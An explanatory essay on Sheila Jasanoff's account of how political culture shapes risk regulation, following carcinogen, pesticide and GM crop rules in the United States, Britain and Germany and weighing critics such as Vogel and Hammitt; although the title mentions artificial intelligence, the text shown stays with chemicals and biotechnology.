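# Sheila Jasanoff on political culture and risk regulation, from chemicals to artificial intelligence

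## How the same evidence can lead to different rules

Governments rely heavily on science when they regulate chemicals, medicines or new technologies, and the science is mostly international. Officials in Bonn, London and Washington can all read the same study of a substance, yet they often write different rules. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies (the study of how science and technology work in society), has spent much of her career explaining why. She trained in law, and founded and directs the Program on Science, Technology and Society at the Harvard Kennedy School.

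Two early books set out Jasanoff's account. Brickman, Jasanoff and Ilgen's *Controlling Chemicals* (1985) compares the politics of chemical regulation in Europe and the United States. Jasanoff's *Risk Management and Political Culture* (1986) looks only at carcinogens, the substances that cause cancer, in several Western democracies. Both books found that governments with much the same science controlled the same hazards differently, and both traced the difference to national politics. Rules can differ without anyone getting the science wrong, which is easiest to see by following one experiment from the laboratory to the rule.

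### From a rat study to a legal limit

Regulators divide the work in two. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how serious a harm is. Risk management means deciding what to do about a risk once somebody has assessed it. The classic statement of the division is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a study that the US Congress ordered after a decade of bitter fights over chemicals. It breaks assessment into four steps:

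1. Hazard identification: does the chemical cause the harm at all?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the probability of harm change with the dose?
3. Exposure assessment: how much of the chemical do people actually take in?
4. Risk characterization: how large is the resulting risk, and how uncertain is the estimate?

Risk management then weighs the answer against engineering data and against social, economic and political concerns.

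In a cancer test on animals, a laboratory gives groups of rats different daily doses of a chemical, gives one group none, and counts the tumours. This can show that the chemical causes cancer in rats, and it supplies a few points on the dose-response curve. But people usually meet the chemical at doses far below those the rats received. Someone has to estimate the risk at low doses from the results at high ones, and the experiment alone does not show how.

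In this invented example, each group has 50 rats, and all doses are in milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Real tests are often about this size. *Scientific Considerations for Evaluating Cancer Bioassays Conducted by the Ramazzini Institute* gives 50 animals of each sex per dose as typical for US government tests. Rats given 100 mg develop 5 more tumours than rats given nothing, an extra risk of 10%. Rats given 10 mg develop no extra tumours.

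The clean result at 10 mg could mean that the dose is harmless, or that it carries a small risk that the experiment happened to miss. If risk rises with dose in a straight line from zero, a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk, which is 1%. With an extra risk of 1% per rat, the chance that none of the 50 rats would develop an extra tumour is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one extra tumour at that dose, the laboratory would need about 300 rats.

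The regulator still needs a limit, and there are two well-known ways to get one.

The first assumes that the straight line holds at low doses. An extra risk of 10% at 100 mg works out at 0.1%, or one in a thousand, for each milligram. If the target is no more than one extra cancer per million people, the permitted dose is 0.001 mg. According to *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1983 study, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed one in a million during the 1970s as the lifetime cancer risk below which it would ignore traces of animal drugs in meat.

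The second method takes the highest dose that did no visible harm and divides it by a safety factor, usually 100. Dividing 10 mg by 100 gives 0.1 mg. The National Academies' *Problems of Risk Estimation* traces the factor to two toxicologists, Lehman and Fitzhugh, who proposed it in 1954 as a practical way to handle uncertainty. They allowed a factor of 10 because people might be more sensitive than animals, and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others.

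So one experiment yields two limits, the second a hundred times higher than the first. If the straight line is right, the higher limit exposes people to a risk of one in ten thousand. If there is a threshold, a dose below which the chemical does nothing, the lower limit may add compliance costs without making anyone safer. Testing more rats would reduce the uncertainty but could hardly remove it, because at 0.001 mg the straight line predicts only one extra tumour among a million animals.

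The two methods in the example do not represent particular countries. The US Food and Drug Administration used both, applying safety factors to ordinary poisons while it was developing risk estimates for carcinogens. A factor of 100 is also not normally used for a carcinogen. Toxicologists have mostly treated carcinogens as an exception to the rule that a small enough dose is harmless, although the National Academies chapter recounts that regulators once used safety factors for radiation, which does cause cancer. *Mode of action-based risk assessment of genotoxic carcinogens* describes a newer approach, in which assessors start with a cautious estimate of the dose that gives 10% extra risk and check whether exposures are at least 10,000 times lower. For the invented chemical, that would mean 0.01 mg at most, which falls between the results of the other two methods.

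Both methods are less certain than their arithmetic suggests. The safety factor depends on a "no-effect" dose, and small studies miss effects more often than large ones do. A small study is therefore likely to produce a higher no-effect dose, as the National Academies point out. The calculation makes no explicit correction for this, so a weaker experiment can lead to a more lenient limit. The straight-line sum assumes that the same dose per kilogram has the same effect in a rat and a person. Researchers on cancer drugs found that doses carry over better between species by body surface area than by weight, and on that basis a mouse needs about twelve times as much per kilogram as a human does.

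Fitting a more elaborate curve does not remove the difficulty. For illustration, the National Academies fitted one to data on brain damage in rats that had eaten the disinfectant hexachlorophene. At a very low human dose, the best estimate of the risk was about 3 in 100,000. The 95% interval ran from 3 in 100 million to nearly 1 in 10, so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative.

### Where the policy comes in

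The choice between the straight line and the safety factor is made during the scientific assessment, before costs or jobs are considered, yet it is partly a choice about how cautious to be when the evidence runs out. This complicates the simple version of the two-part scheme, in which scientists assess and politicians then manage. Jasanoff (1999), in *The Songlines of Risk*, criticised the 1983 study for separating technical analysis from political deliberation. That criticism is a little harsh, because the National Research Council committee acknowledged that policy choices enter at each step of an assessment, and coined the term "risk assessment policy" for them. It wanted to keep those choices distinct from the later decision about what to do. Jasanoff's criticism applies better to people who took the distinction to mean that assessment is free of politics.

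Lynn (1986), in *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, found that scientists' views on carcinogens differed by employer. She interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists (specialists in workplace hazards) working for American industry, government and universities. Among the industry scientists, 80% agreed that thresholds exist for carcinogens, compared with 37% of the government scientists. The 1983 committee had found no conclusive biological evidence for either view. Lynn also asked whether a chemical that definitely causes tumours in animals should count as a carcinogen for humans, and 69% of government scientists agreed, compared with 27% of those in industry.

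Lynn found that age, sex, region, religion and family background did not explain the pattern. Her interviews don't show whether the job shaped the belief or the belief led people to the job. Either way, experts in one country with access to the same literature disagreed about the assumption that separates 0.001 mg from 0.1 mg. Something other than scientists' views must therefore help determine whose reading the government adopts as the basis for a national rule.

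### The expectation of convergence

In *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality*, a chapter published in 2000, Jasanoff recalls that policy analysts at first expected national differences in regulation to fade as governments came to rely more on science. She doesn't name these analysts, but their expectation follows from the ordinary view that science is universal. If the facts about a pesticide or a power station are the same everywhere, shared knowledge ought to override local politics.

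Jasanoff notes that rich democracies took up many of the same problems at roughly the same time, with similar priorities in their legislation. But their policies on specific risks did not converge, even where governments cited the same research. And when countries did reach the same outcome, as when most of Europe and the United States informally stopped building nuclear power stations, their technical justifications were not always the same.

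Many explanations for these differences do not involve culture. The most obvious is economic interest. Countries whose factories caused acid rain, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, pushed less hard for controls than Canada and Norway, where the rain fell. Other writers blame history, public ignorance of science, protest movements or weak leaders. Jasanoff objects that these explanations are ad hoc, relying on economics in one case and history in the next, so that no general pattern emerges. That objection is not decisive by itself, because different cases might really have different causes.

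Her better argument is that a government's approach stays recognisably the same across quite unrelated problems, as researchers who compare countries keep finding. If we explained each issue separately, we would have to treat that similarity as a coincidence.

### Political culture, and whether it explains anything

This persistent manner is called political culture, meaning the lasting features of a country's politics that give its government's actions a national character, whatever the issue. Political scientists earlier used the term mainly for what people think and feel. The encyclopedia article *Political Culture* defines it as the attitudes, beliefs and sentiments that give order and meaning to a political process, and in the 1960s political scientists tried to measure these with surveys. Jasanoff puts more weight on what governments and their institutions do: how they consult, whom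 they trust and what they accept as proof.

Jasanoff reports that many scholars see political culture as only "the residue that remains" when every other explanation has failed. An analyst accounts for economics, history and party politics, then calls any remaining difference culture, which labels the difference without explaining it. Worse, the reasoning can be circular, if the only evidence for a cautious culture is the cautious rule that the culture is supposed to explain. Jasanoff also concedes that political culture is hard to measure. There are other explanations too. The review *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* sets out eight frameworks that give eight possible answers, and only some of them include culture.

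The objection is serious but can be met, at least in principle. A critic can fairly ask for a mechanism by which the culture shapes the rule, and for a description of the culture that does not depend on that rule. Someone should be able to write that description from how a country runs its hearings and picks its experts, before knowing what limit it set.

Jasanoff sorts the existing theories of why policies differ into three families. Structural theories start from the formal division of power. For instance, an agency that both promotes and regulates an industry will tend to accept more risk than one that only regulates it. She thinks these theories explain a good deal but have trouble explaining change, because they take institutions as given. Functional theories treat risk as a recurring threat that every society must handle, and attribute differences in policy to differences in how societies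 perceive the threat. The best known, from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, links beliefs about nature to a few basic types of social organisation, such as hierarchies and markets. Jasanoff doubts that so few types can describe a whole nation. Interpretive theories focus on how people make sense of events, and the language and methods they use to do so. She favours this third family, though she uses all three.

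For the description, the 2000 chapter offers five dimensions on which to compare countries:

- Framing is the choice of what counts as the problem and its causes, which leaves other things out.
- Style of regulation is the usual way a government deals with industry, experts and the public when it makes and enforces rules.
- Acceptable evidence is the kind of proof that officials and the public will take as grounds for a decision, such as a calculated number or an overall judgement of the studies.
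- Forms of expertise are the grounds on which somebody counts as an expert, which may be technical knowledge alone or also experience and ties to an affected group.
- The nature of standards is the form that rules take, from uniform limits with legal penalties to terms that officials negotiate with each firm.

An observer can check most of these dimensions without knowing how strict a country's limits are, which partly answers the residue objection. But the dimensions are not independent of one another. A government that insists on quantitative risk assessment, which expresses risk as a number, chooses what evidence is acceptable. It also partly chooses its experts, since somebody must run the models, and it affects how the risk is framed. In Jasanoff's account, the method usually follows one substance at a time, rarely captures the combined effects of several exposures, and gives little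 weight to behaviour that increases the risk, such as smoking among asbestos workers. Differences between two countries on all five dimensions may therefore come from only one or two basic choices.

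## Chemicals: what the 1985 and 1986 studies found

Jasanoff drew the five dimensions from comparative studies of regulation, including the two books on chemicals from the 1980s. *Controlling Chemicals* covers the United States, Britain, France and West Germany at a time when American rules on toxic substances were often stricter. Jasanoff later summed up its main result: the European governments did not give carcinogens the same priority as the American government did, or build comparable programmes of testing and risk assessment. *Risk Management and Political Culture* is much shorter, at 93 pages, and adds Canada to the comparison. Cohen (1999), in *Risk, Culture and Social Theory in Comparative Perspective*, quotes Jasanoff's complaint in that book that "surprisingly little comparative research" existed on how societies control risks. Jasanoff argued that policy analysts treated each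 country's decisions as the product of its own laws and doubted that lessons from one country would apply in another.

Two articles from the same period give the reasoning in more detail. *Science and the Politics of Toxic Chemical Regulation* (Brickman, 1984) explains the contrast between America and Europe in five pages, with examples from food additives, pesticides and the workplace. *Science and the Limits of Administrative Rule-Making* (Jasanoff, 1982) examines statutes, court rulings and the official record of one huge American proceeding, then compares West German and British law on the same problem.

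### Why American agencies lean on science

Officials have to get people to accept their decisions as rightful, which is called legitimation. Brickman names three ways to do this: relying on the authority of their office (hierarchy), bringing the affected parties into the decision (cooptation), and appealing to science.

American regulators have little access to hierarchy or cooptation. Congress writes detailed statutes, keeps amending them and calls officials in to explain themselves. Courts review the rules, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget had recently begun to review them too. A company or campaign group that loses in one place can try another, so no single body can settle a question for good. Regulators therefore look for authority that doesn't depend on their own position, and science is the obvious source. Brickman points to the agencies' large research programmes,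 their recruitment of technical specialists and the elaborate scientific documents that accompany their rules.

But once a rule rests on science, the way to defeat the rule is to attack the science. American institutions, in Brickman's phrase, "both place science on a pedestal and work to knock it off." American law makes such attacks easy, because it guarantees outsiders access to official documents and several chances to put their views on the record. Each side hires experts, defends its own studies as objective and looks for unproven assumptions in its opponents' studies. There are plenty to find, since a single rat experiment can support limits a hundredfold apart. The dispute makes the uncertainty public, and the science loses some of the authority that made it attractive.

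European officials started from a stronger position. Ministers normally had a parliamentary majority, courts rarely intervened, and the public tended to defer to the civil service. Interest groups did most of their lobbying through standing advisory committees, where they sat alongside scientists and officials. In France, the Higher Council on Public Hygiene advised on food additives. West Germany's Committee on Hazardous Substances in the Workplace advised the labour ministry. Britain had several such committees for health and safety at work, under a commission made up of government, employers and unions.

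Members of these committees had reason to compromise, since their influence depended on the committee continuing to function. They could also bargain openly with one another about who would gain and lose, without disguising the bargain as a technical argument. Brickman describes how the French Ecotoxicity Evaluation Committee worked: industry supplied test data that followed standard protocols, one member wrote a report, and the full committee recommended an action. This took a few months, while the American equivalent took years and thousands of hours of work.

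Most of this explanation concerns institutions. Public deference to officials is a cultural trait in the ordinary sense, but a parliamentary majority is a constitutional feature that would protect a minister in many different cultures. Canada is close to the United States in many ways, but according to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990), a review essay that covers the 1986 book, Jasanoff found its style nearer to Europe's: "informal, confidential, consultative, and cooperative." Canada also has a parliamentary government, however, so its case doesn't show whether culture or institutions explain that style.

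Jasanoff likewise found that Britain and West Germany, despite very different legal traditions, avoided American-style conflict using the same basic techniques. The United States was the exception, a theme that *American Exceptionalism and the Political Acknowledgment of Risk* (Jasanoff 1990) took up again. These findings do not refute the claim about political culture, because Jasanoff's definition of it includes institutions, but they do mean that the separation of powers explains much of the difference.

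### The Delaney clause

Congress sometimes left its agencies very little discretion. When it revised the law on food additives in 1958, Representative James Delaney of New York added a provision barring approval of any additive "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal." The Delaney clause sets the legal limit for a carcinogenic additive at zero, regardless of its estimated risk or benefits.

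The clause had respectable scientific support. Jasanoff traces it to a 1956 symposium of the International Union Against Cancer, where experts said that a substance shown to cause cancer in any animal at any dose should not be considered harmless in food. At the time, no institution had yet tested chemicals systematically, and chemists could not detect residues of a few parts per billion, so legislators could reasonably expect the ban to cover only a few substances. As instruments improved, chemists found traces of suspected carcinogens in more and more foods.

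The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) coped by using the clause's loose wording, which left it to decide whether a test was "appropriate" and whether a substance had "induced" the cancer. When a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised suspicions about nitrite, a preservative, the FDA sent the results to independent consultants. They found no statistically significant increase in malignant tumours, and the agency did not ban nitrite. Congress had to pass a law to prevent an unpopular ban only in the case of saccharin, in 1977.

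This flexibility had limits. In *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff (1993) recounts a later case about colour additives, which were subject to their own version of the clause. A scientific panel had supported the FDA's view that the cancer risk was trivial, but the court held that the panel's advice made no difference because the statute plainly required a ban. According to Short, the 1986 book described zero risk as impracticable but found a working consensus that proven carcinogens deserved the strictest standards available.

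The FDA's record complicates a simple contrast between countries. For about two decades the agency handled carcinogens case by case, published no general criteria for judging animal tests and avoided most lawsuits. Jasanoff compares this approach to that of Britain and Germany.

### Judicialization, and a record of 250,000 pages

According to Short, Jasanoff attributes the American style of regulation partly to "the extraordinary judicialization of the American administrative process" over the preceding forty years, along with freedom-of-information law and the tradition of public hearings. Judicialization is the spread of courts and court-like procedure into the work of government, with formal hearings, opposing witnesses, a complete written record and, very often, a lawsuit.

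Jasanoff's 1982 article shows what this meant at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety. Whenever OSHA regulated a carcinogen, such as asbestos or vinyl chloride, the same arguments about animal tests and studies of workers came up again. In 1977 the agency proposed to have these arguments once, in public, and then apply the answers to every later substance. The proceeding took more than three years, included testimony from at least 54 experts, and produced a record of over 250,000 pages. The resulting rule filled almost 300 pages of the government's official journal, and the chemical industry immediately sued.

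One dispute was about the high doses used in animal tests. Laboratories usually give some animals the highest dose that won't shorten their lives except by causing cancer. Industry scientists objected that a massive dose can cause cancer simply by overwhelming the body's ability to break the chemical down. OSHA thought the evidence for this was thin. It agreed to hear the argument only from companies that could show, among other things, that the cancer-causing breakdown products did not form at lower doses. Jasanoff thought nobody could meet these conditions with the science of the time.

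OSHA would also consider a study of people that found no extra cancer only if the subjects had been exposed for at least 20 years and followed for at least 30, and if the group was large enough to reveal a 50% increase in cancer. It set no matching conditions for studies that did find extra cancer. Jasanoff accepts that many of the studies industry submitted were poor, and that a law meant to protect workers might justify the asymmetry, but she objects that OSHA presented a policy choice as quality control. Her objection seems right. Given Brickman's account, one would also expect an agency that has to defend every choice as science to do this.

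West Germany dealt with the same problem through two committees. The first, a group of industrial and academic scientists under the national research foundation, set safe workplace levels for most toxic substances. It set no levels for carcinogens, because it agreed with the widely held view that nobody had a valid method for finding a safe one. Instead, it published a list of them, updated every year. A second committee, with members from unions, industry and medicine, then advised on an enforceable limit for each listed substance, taking account of cost and technical feasibility as well as risk. Britain put the main duty on manufacturers and employers. Its Advisory Committee on Toxic Substances, which included both unions and management, settled disputes out of public view.

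German and American authorities agreed on the most contentious premise, that science could not identify a safe dose of a carcinogen, but they used that judgment differently. The stronger claim, that political culture affects scientific judgment itself, needs evidence beyond this case.

### How culture could enter the scientific judgment

In his review, Short attributes that claim to the 1986 book. He writes that Western democracies used varied and changing criteria to identify and classify carcinogens, defined risk assessment differently, and divided the work between scientists and officials in different ways. In his view, Jasanoff's comparison shows that the science of carcinogen control is "socially constructed" along with the policy. This means that, even if the tumours are real, people have to decide which ones count, and those decisions follow national habits.

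The best-known difference is in how governments assessed cancer risk. Jasanoff, citing the 1986 book, says that European governments avoided formal calculations and preferred a qualitative judgment on the weight of the evidence, while American agencies put great effort into quantitative estimates. She connects this to the law. American officials could use a calculation to defend a decision in court, where a judge can strike it down as "arbitrary or capricious," while European officials seldom had to face a judge.

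The American preference for numbers was fairly recent, however. The Delaney clause requires no estimate of risk. OSHA's 1980 policy called for the lowest "feasible" exposure to the most dangerous carcinogens, not for a calculated level of risk. Jasanoff says American policymakers moved towards formal methods "over time," under pressure from courts and competitors. Quantification looks more like a response to judicialization than a long-standing national trait.

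Countries also differed over who was entitled to judge. European committees openly included representatives of interest groups, whereas American agencies wanted advisers with technical credentials and no visible political ties. Jasanoff recounts that American scientists vigorously rejected a proposal to give industry and environmental groups designated seats on the science board of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In another paper on carcinogen disputes, Jasanoff describes scientists, officials and interest groups competing to define where science ends and policy begins, because that boundary determines who gets to interpret the evidence.

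### Aldrin and dieldrin in two countries

Two related insecticides, aldrin and dieldrin, provide the closest thing to a test. In *Carcinogenic Risk Assessment in the United States and Great Britain*, Gillespie, Eva and Johnston (1979) asked why the American authorities judged them carcinogenic and the British authorities, with the same evidence, did not.

The United States reached its decision through a legal contest. The Environmental Law Reporter (1974) explains that the EPA could move to cancel a pesticide's registration, and the manufacturer could demand a hearing before an administrative judge. If waiting would create an "imminent hazard," the agency could suspend the product in the meantime. Either decision could go to a federal appeals court. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, had pressed for action against the two chemicals.

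Jasanoff notes that a 1972 law required the EPA to re-register some 35,000 pesticides and allowed only ninety days for a final decision in a cancellation case. To avoid arguing every point again, the agency's lawyers put nine "principles" of carcinogenicity into their 1974 brief. Under these, a chemical that produced even benign tumours counted as a carcinogen, thresholds had no practical significance, and a substance that caused tumours in a valid animal test was a hazard to people. Jasanoff observes that nearly all nine mix science with policy.

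Manufacturers attacked the principles, and the EPA softened them in its final decision to avoid endangering the suspension. The appeals court upheld the suspension in 1975. It accepted that results from mice might be "quantitatively imprecise" as a guide to humans but found them sufficient. The judges had wanted a reasoned and open policy, which the principles supplied, but many cancer experts objected to fixed principles on questions they were still debating. The EPA expanded the list to seventeen principles and asked for them to be officially recognized as facts in later pesticide cases, but it failed each time. In 1976 it issued much more cautious guidelines.

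Gillespie and colleagues attribute the opposite British conclusion to several factors that reinforced one another, not to a single cause. These include uncertain evidence and different standards of carcinogenicity, which they link to different social and scientific commitments. The finding is good support for the 1986 claim because the countries disagreed about whether the chemicals were carcinogens at all, which is a question of risk assessment. It also comes from researchers outside Jasanoff's team. But it covers only one pair of pesticides, and an explanation based on several factors is more modest than one based on political culture.

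The scientific argument went on for decades. In 1987 the EPA classified aldrin and dieldrin as probable human carcinogens. It relied largely on liver tumours in mice and considered the human studies inadequate, according to *Reassessment of human cancer risk of aldrin/dieldrin* (Stevenson, Walborg and colleagues, 1999). Some toxicologists have since argued that dieldrin causes these tumours by a process that does not apply to people. If they are right, the British conclusion was closer to the truth, whatever the reasons for it.

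### Formaldehyde, where one country gave several answers

The formaldehyde case shows how much can change within a single political culture. Mayo's *Toward a More Objective Understanding of the Evidence of Carcinogenic Risk* (1988) describes how an institute funded by the chemical industry found nasal cancers in rats exposed to formaldehyde and told the EPA in November 1980. A panel of government-convened scientists concluded that formaldehyde should be presumed to pose a cancer risk to humans, and an EPA assessment followed in February 1981. The agency then reversed its recommendation under the new Reagan administration, without new data.

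Other agencies were also split over formaldehyde at the time. In January 1982 OSHA refused a union request for an emergency limit on workplace formaldehyde. A month later the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which is independent of the president's departments, voted to ban home insulation foam made with the chemical.

Lasting national features cannot explain a reversal that took about a year. The change of government explains it much better, and a comparison of the United States with Europe might have come out differently in 1982 than in 1980. Political culture may still explain the form of the dispute. American officials who wanted a different policy had to argue about the evidence from rats, because they could not simply invoke a minister's authority or a deal between unions and employers.

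### Was the American style worse?

Short reports that Jasanoff, in the 1986 book, considered American procedure needlessly cumbersome, slow and expensive, and thought it could paralyse decisions and weaken the government's capacity to act. The OSHA proceeding supports her view.

Brickman's assessment is more evenly balanced. He credits the American system with producing more information, trying harder to separate facts from values and making it more difficult for anyone to gain power by monopolising knowledge. The European systems contained conflict better and kept science out of the political fight, but the public could not tell how much of a decision was science and how much was bargaining, and governments made less use of what science could offer. The committees he describes "papered over" uncertainty, which made agreement easier but did not help workers who wanted to know how uncertain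 the limit was.

Short objects more sharply on behalf of that worker. He writes that Jasanoff, like Aaron Wildavsky, whom he reviews in the same essay, says nothing about the hard realities facing people directly at risk and plays down distrust. People often can't choose a safer job or afford an alternative product, and companies and officials have sometimes withheld what they knew. On this view, the hearings and lawsuits are a reasonable response to experience, and the delay they cause may be worth accepting.

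Unions had seats on the British and German committees, so exposed workers were at least represented. In her 1982 article, Jasanoff asks American reformers to borrow from Europe without giving up openness and public accountability. She takes distrust more seriously in her later work, warning in the 2000 chapter that closed systems can hide considerable public alienation, which may erupt into mass protest. If so, some of the calm that Brickman admired in Europe was only apparent.

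Jasanoff's 1993 article goes further, using American cases with different outcomes to show that compromise does not require secrecy. When the FDA reviewed sulfites, preservatives that can cause severe reactions in some people, its expert panel held a public meeting with consumer groups, industry and scientists. The panel had initially preferred warning labels but then recommended a partial ban, which the FDA adopted without serious opposition. The EPA's review of Alar, a chemical used on growing plants, was more adversarial, and the agency's scientific panel rejected its evidence of cancer. Environmentalists suspected the panel of siding with industry, and the public eventually trusted a campaign group's risk estimate more than the panel's judgment.

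Short's point about the people exposed is harder to answer because neither Brickman's article nor Jasanoff's 1982 one compares how much of any chemical workers breathed in under the two systems. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether a quick European settlement protected people sooner than an American lawsuit or was quick because industry could easily accept the limit.

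## Genetic engineering and precaution: how the claim fared after 1986

In the 1970s biologists learned to move genes from one species to another, and governments had to decide whether the technique itself needed controlling. This let Jasanoff test whether the pattern she had found with chemicals held for a new technology. She compared the United States, Britain and Germany in *Product, process, or programme*, a chapter first published in 1995, and returned to the comparison many times.

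### Product, process and programme

American officials worried about genetic engineering at first, then decided that it posed no special danger. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) describes the Coordinated Framework, a 1986 White House policy under which agencies regulated genetically modified (GM) products using existing laws. On this view, regulators should judge a modified maize plant by whether it is safe, not by how the breeder made it.

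Britain treated the process of genetic engineering as new and uncertain enough to need its own oversight. Jasanoff (2008), in *Trading Uncertainties*, gives two reasons. Molecular biologists led the American debate and stressed how precisely they could alter a gene, whereas British advisory bodies also included ecologists, who asked what engineered plants would do outdoors. The British state also runs the National Health Service, so it has to care for people harmed by failed innovations.

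Germans feared physical harm from genetic engineering, but with the Nazi era in mind they also feared that science, industry and the state would together gain unchecked power over life. The uncertain risks also seemed to undercut the constitution's guarantee of protection against industrial hazards. Germany therefore passed a law on genetic engineering that covered the whole programme of research and use. In 2004 parliament added a strict law on GM crops, with a national register, limits on the land farmers could plant, and compensation for neighbours whose fields the crops contaminated.

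By 2000, about five years after the first GM crops went on sale, the United States had almost three quarters of the world's GM acreage. In Britain, however, the public rejected GM food. After a 2003 national consultation called *GM Nation?*, the government approved one GM maize and refused two other crops.

This is good evidence for the claim about political culture, because the three countries had access to the same molecular biology and disagreed about what the hazard was. But the British case fits its label less neatly. Jasanoff's 2005 article describes early British policy as relatively permissive, like the American one. The climate changed in 1996, when it emerged that government advisers had wrongly predicted that "mad cow" disease would not spread from cattle to people. Her 2008 article puts more weight on British caution before that scandal. If the 2005 account is right, one food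 disaster explains much of what the theory attributes to lasting habits.

### Economic interest

Jasanoff's 2000 chapter also considers a simpler explanation, that governments write rules that suit their own industries. She accepts that this is plausible where the costs and benefits of a rule fall unevenly between countries. France, for example, relies heavily on nuclear power, and other scholars have used this to explain its muted anti-nuclear protest and calm response to Chernobyl. But she argues that economic interest fits only a limited number of cases, because governments often adopt policies that burden their own producers, such as European environmental precaution.

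GM crops are a harder case because trade was at stake. In 2003 the United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the European Union (EU) had no scientific basis for its halt in approving them. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had maintained an unlawful moratorium from 1999 to 2003. It also found that several member states had banned approved products without the required risk assessment.

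Jasanoff (2013), in *Epistemic Subsidiarity*, rejects protectionism as the explanation for Europe's resistance. She points out that European governments often supported GM imports, but the public refused them. She also finds no persuasive evidence that Europeans knew less about the subject than Americans did. Surveys around 2000 showed that most Americans didn't realise how many of their staple foods contained GM ingredients.

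Her reply deals well with protectionism in Europe. It does less to rule out economic interest in the United States, where by her own account university biologists and companies agreed early on that the technique needed no special control. The 1986 policy came about a decade before GM crops went on sale, so the later size of the industry can't have caused it, but the hope of profits might have. The surveys also support more than one reading. If most Americans did not know they were eating GM food, their calm is weak evidence that their culture made them willing to accept it.

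### Strictness changes sides

While these disputes went on, the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 brought the precautionary principle into EU law. The principle holds that a serious possible harm can justify action before the science is settled. Its English name translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, one of five basic principles of German environmental law. Jasanoff contrasts precaution with the American language of risk, which lends itself to calculation. Precaution leaves more to judgment and can favour doing nothing when the consequences are too unclear.

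The contrast is easy to exaggerate. European measures must also be proportionate to the expected harm. The International Risk Governance Council notes in *Transatlantic patterns of risk regulation* (2017) that the same treaty article calls for an analysis of costs and benefits, and that several American statutes are precautionary too.

The political scientist David Vogel saw the principle as part of a much larger change. In 1986 he had argued that countries have distinct styles of regulation. His later book, *The Politics of Precaution*, argues that American health, safety and environmental rules were generally stricter than Europe's from 1960 to 1990, and that Europe's then became stricter. His 2012 summary in The Regulatory Review, also titled *The Politics of Precaution*, includes pesticides, car emissions and new drugs among the earlier American examples. The later European ones include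 hormones in beef, GM crops and REACH, the EU's comprehensive law on chemicals.

Vogel gives three causes:

- The European public became more alarmed about risks, while Americans grew more satisfied with the rules they had.
- American politicians split along party lines over regulation, while European leaders tied stricter standards to the growth of the single market.
- American procedures increasingly demanded a stringent risk assessment before a new rule, to avoid regulating harmless things. After several policy failures, Europeans worried more about missing real dangers.

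This is a serious problem for Jasanoff's claim. If a durable political culture made the United States strict about carcinogens in the 1970s, it should have kept the country strict in the 1990s. A constant culture can't by itself explain the change, whereas all three of Vogel's causes can shift within a decade or two.

LSE's *Book review the politics of precaution* (2012) points out that California and some other states adopted stricter limits on vehicle and greenhouse gas emissions than Europe did. Vogel attributes such state laws partly to paralysis in Washington, but they are still a problem for his account because they make it hard to speak of one American attitude to risk.

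### A hundred risks drawn at random

A writer can find a reversal by selecting only cases that reversed. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, instead tested an earlier version of Vogel's argument on a random sample of risks. They collected lists of risks, mostly from academic studies, merged duplicates to leave 2,878, and drew 100 at random. The sample included transport, recreation and terrorism as well as toxic chemicals and food.

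Two of the researchers independently judged which side had the stricter rule in each year from 1970 to 2004. They scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 for a tie or when they couldn't tell, then settled disagreements by discussion. They also rated their confidence in each judgment and calculated the averages with and without weighting by confidence.

Across all the risks and years, the average score was 0.04 with weighting and −0.02 without, and neither figure differs significantly from zero. Between the first five years and the last five, the average moved towards Europe by 0.06 with weighting and 0.12 without. A complete switch from stricter American rules to stricter European ones changes a risk's score by 2, so three such switches among 100 risks would produce the smaller shift and six the larger.

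| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Moved towards stricter European rules | 21 |
| Moved towards stricter American rules | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

Only five of the 21 risks that moved towards Europe switched sides completely. The results suggest at most a slight, statistically weak shift after about 1990, rather than a general reversal.

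The method leans towards finding no difference because the researchers scored a tie when they lacked information, as they did for 12 of the 33 risks in the top row. They also compared written rules without checking enforcement, and gave every risk equal weight.

Vogel objected to the equal weighting, saying that his argument concerned important risks that businesses cause. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013), Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues replied with a preliminary recount. They judged that businesses had caused at least 80 of the 100 risks, and the five complete reversals made up only 6% of those. They also noted that since 1990 American rules had been more precautionary than European ones on tobacco and fine-particle air pollution, arguably the two deadliest risks in either side's research. But they didn't weight the whole sample by importance, so Vogel may still be right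 about a smaller group of prominent issues.

Both sides agree that Europe became the stricter regulator of GM food, climate change and toxic chemicals. Jasanoff therefore has to explain a reversal in chemicals, the subject of the original books, though not a reversal across all risks.

Hammitt and colleagues also conclude that there are "no simple or categorical national styles of regulation," which goes further than their data. Their scores record how strict a rule was, not whether officials defended it with a calculation, a committee or a lawsuit. The scores show that neither side had a consistent level of strictness, but each may still have had a consistent way of defending its rules. Wiener and colleagues argue more narrowly that a static national political culture can't explain the changes. Vogel agrees, and this point is harder to dispute.

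### Explaining change with culture

The three families of theory in Jasanoff's 2000 chapter differ in how well they explain change. She says structural theories, which focus on the formal division of power, can't explain why protest movements spread across borders or why governments come to see an old problem in a new way. The American separation of powers was much the same in 1975 and 1995, so it can't explain why federal rules on chemicals lost their lead.

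A structural explanation works better for Europe, where the institutions did change. According to *The History of Precaution* (2014), recent comparisons mostly set the EU as a whole against the United States, whereas older ones used individual countries. Some of Europe's apparent change in attitude may just reflect the EU's growing powers.

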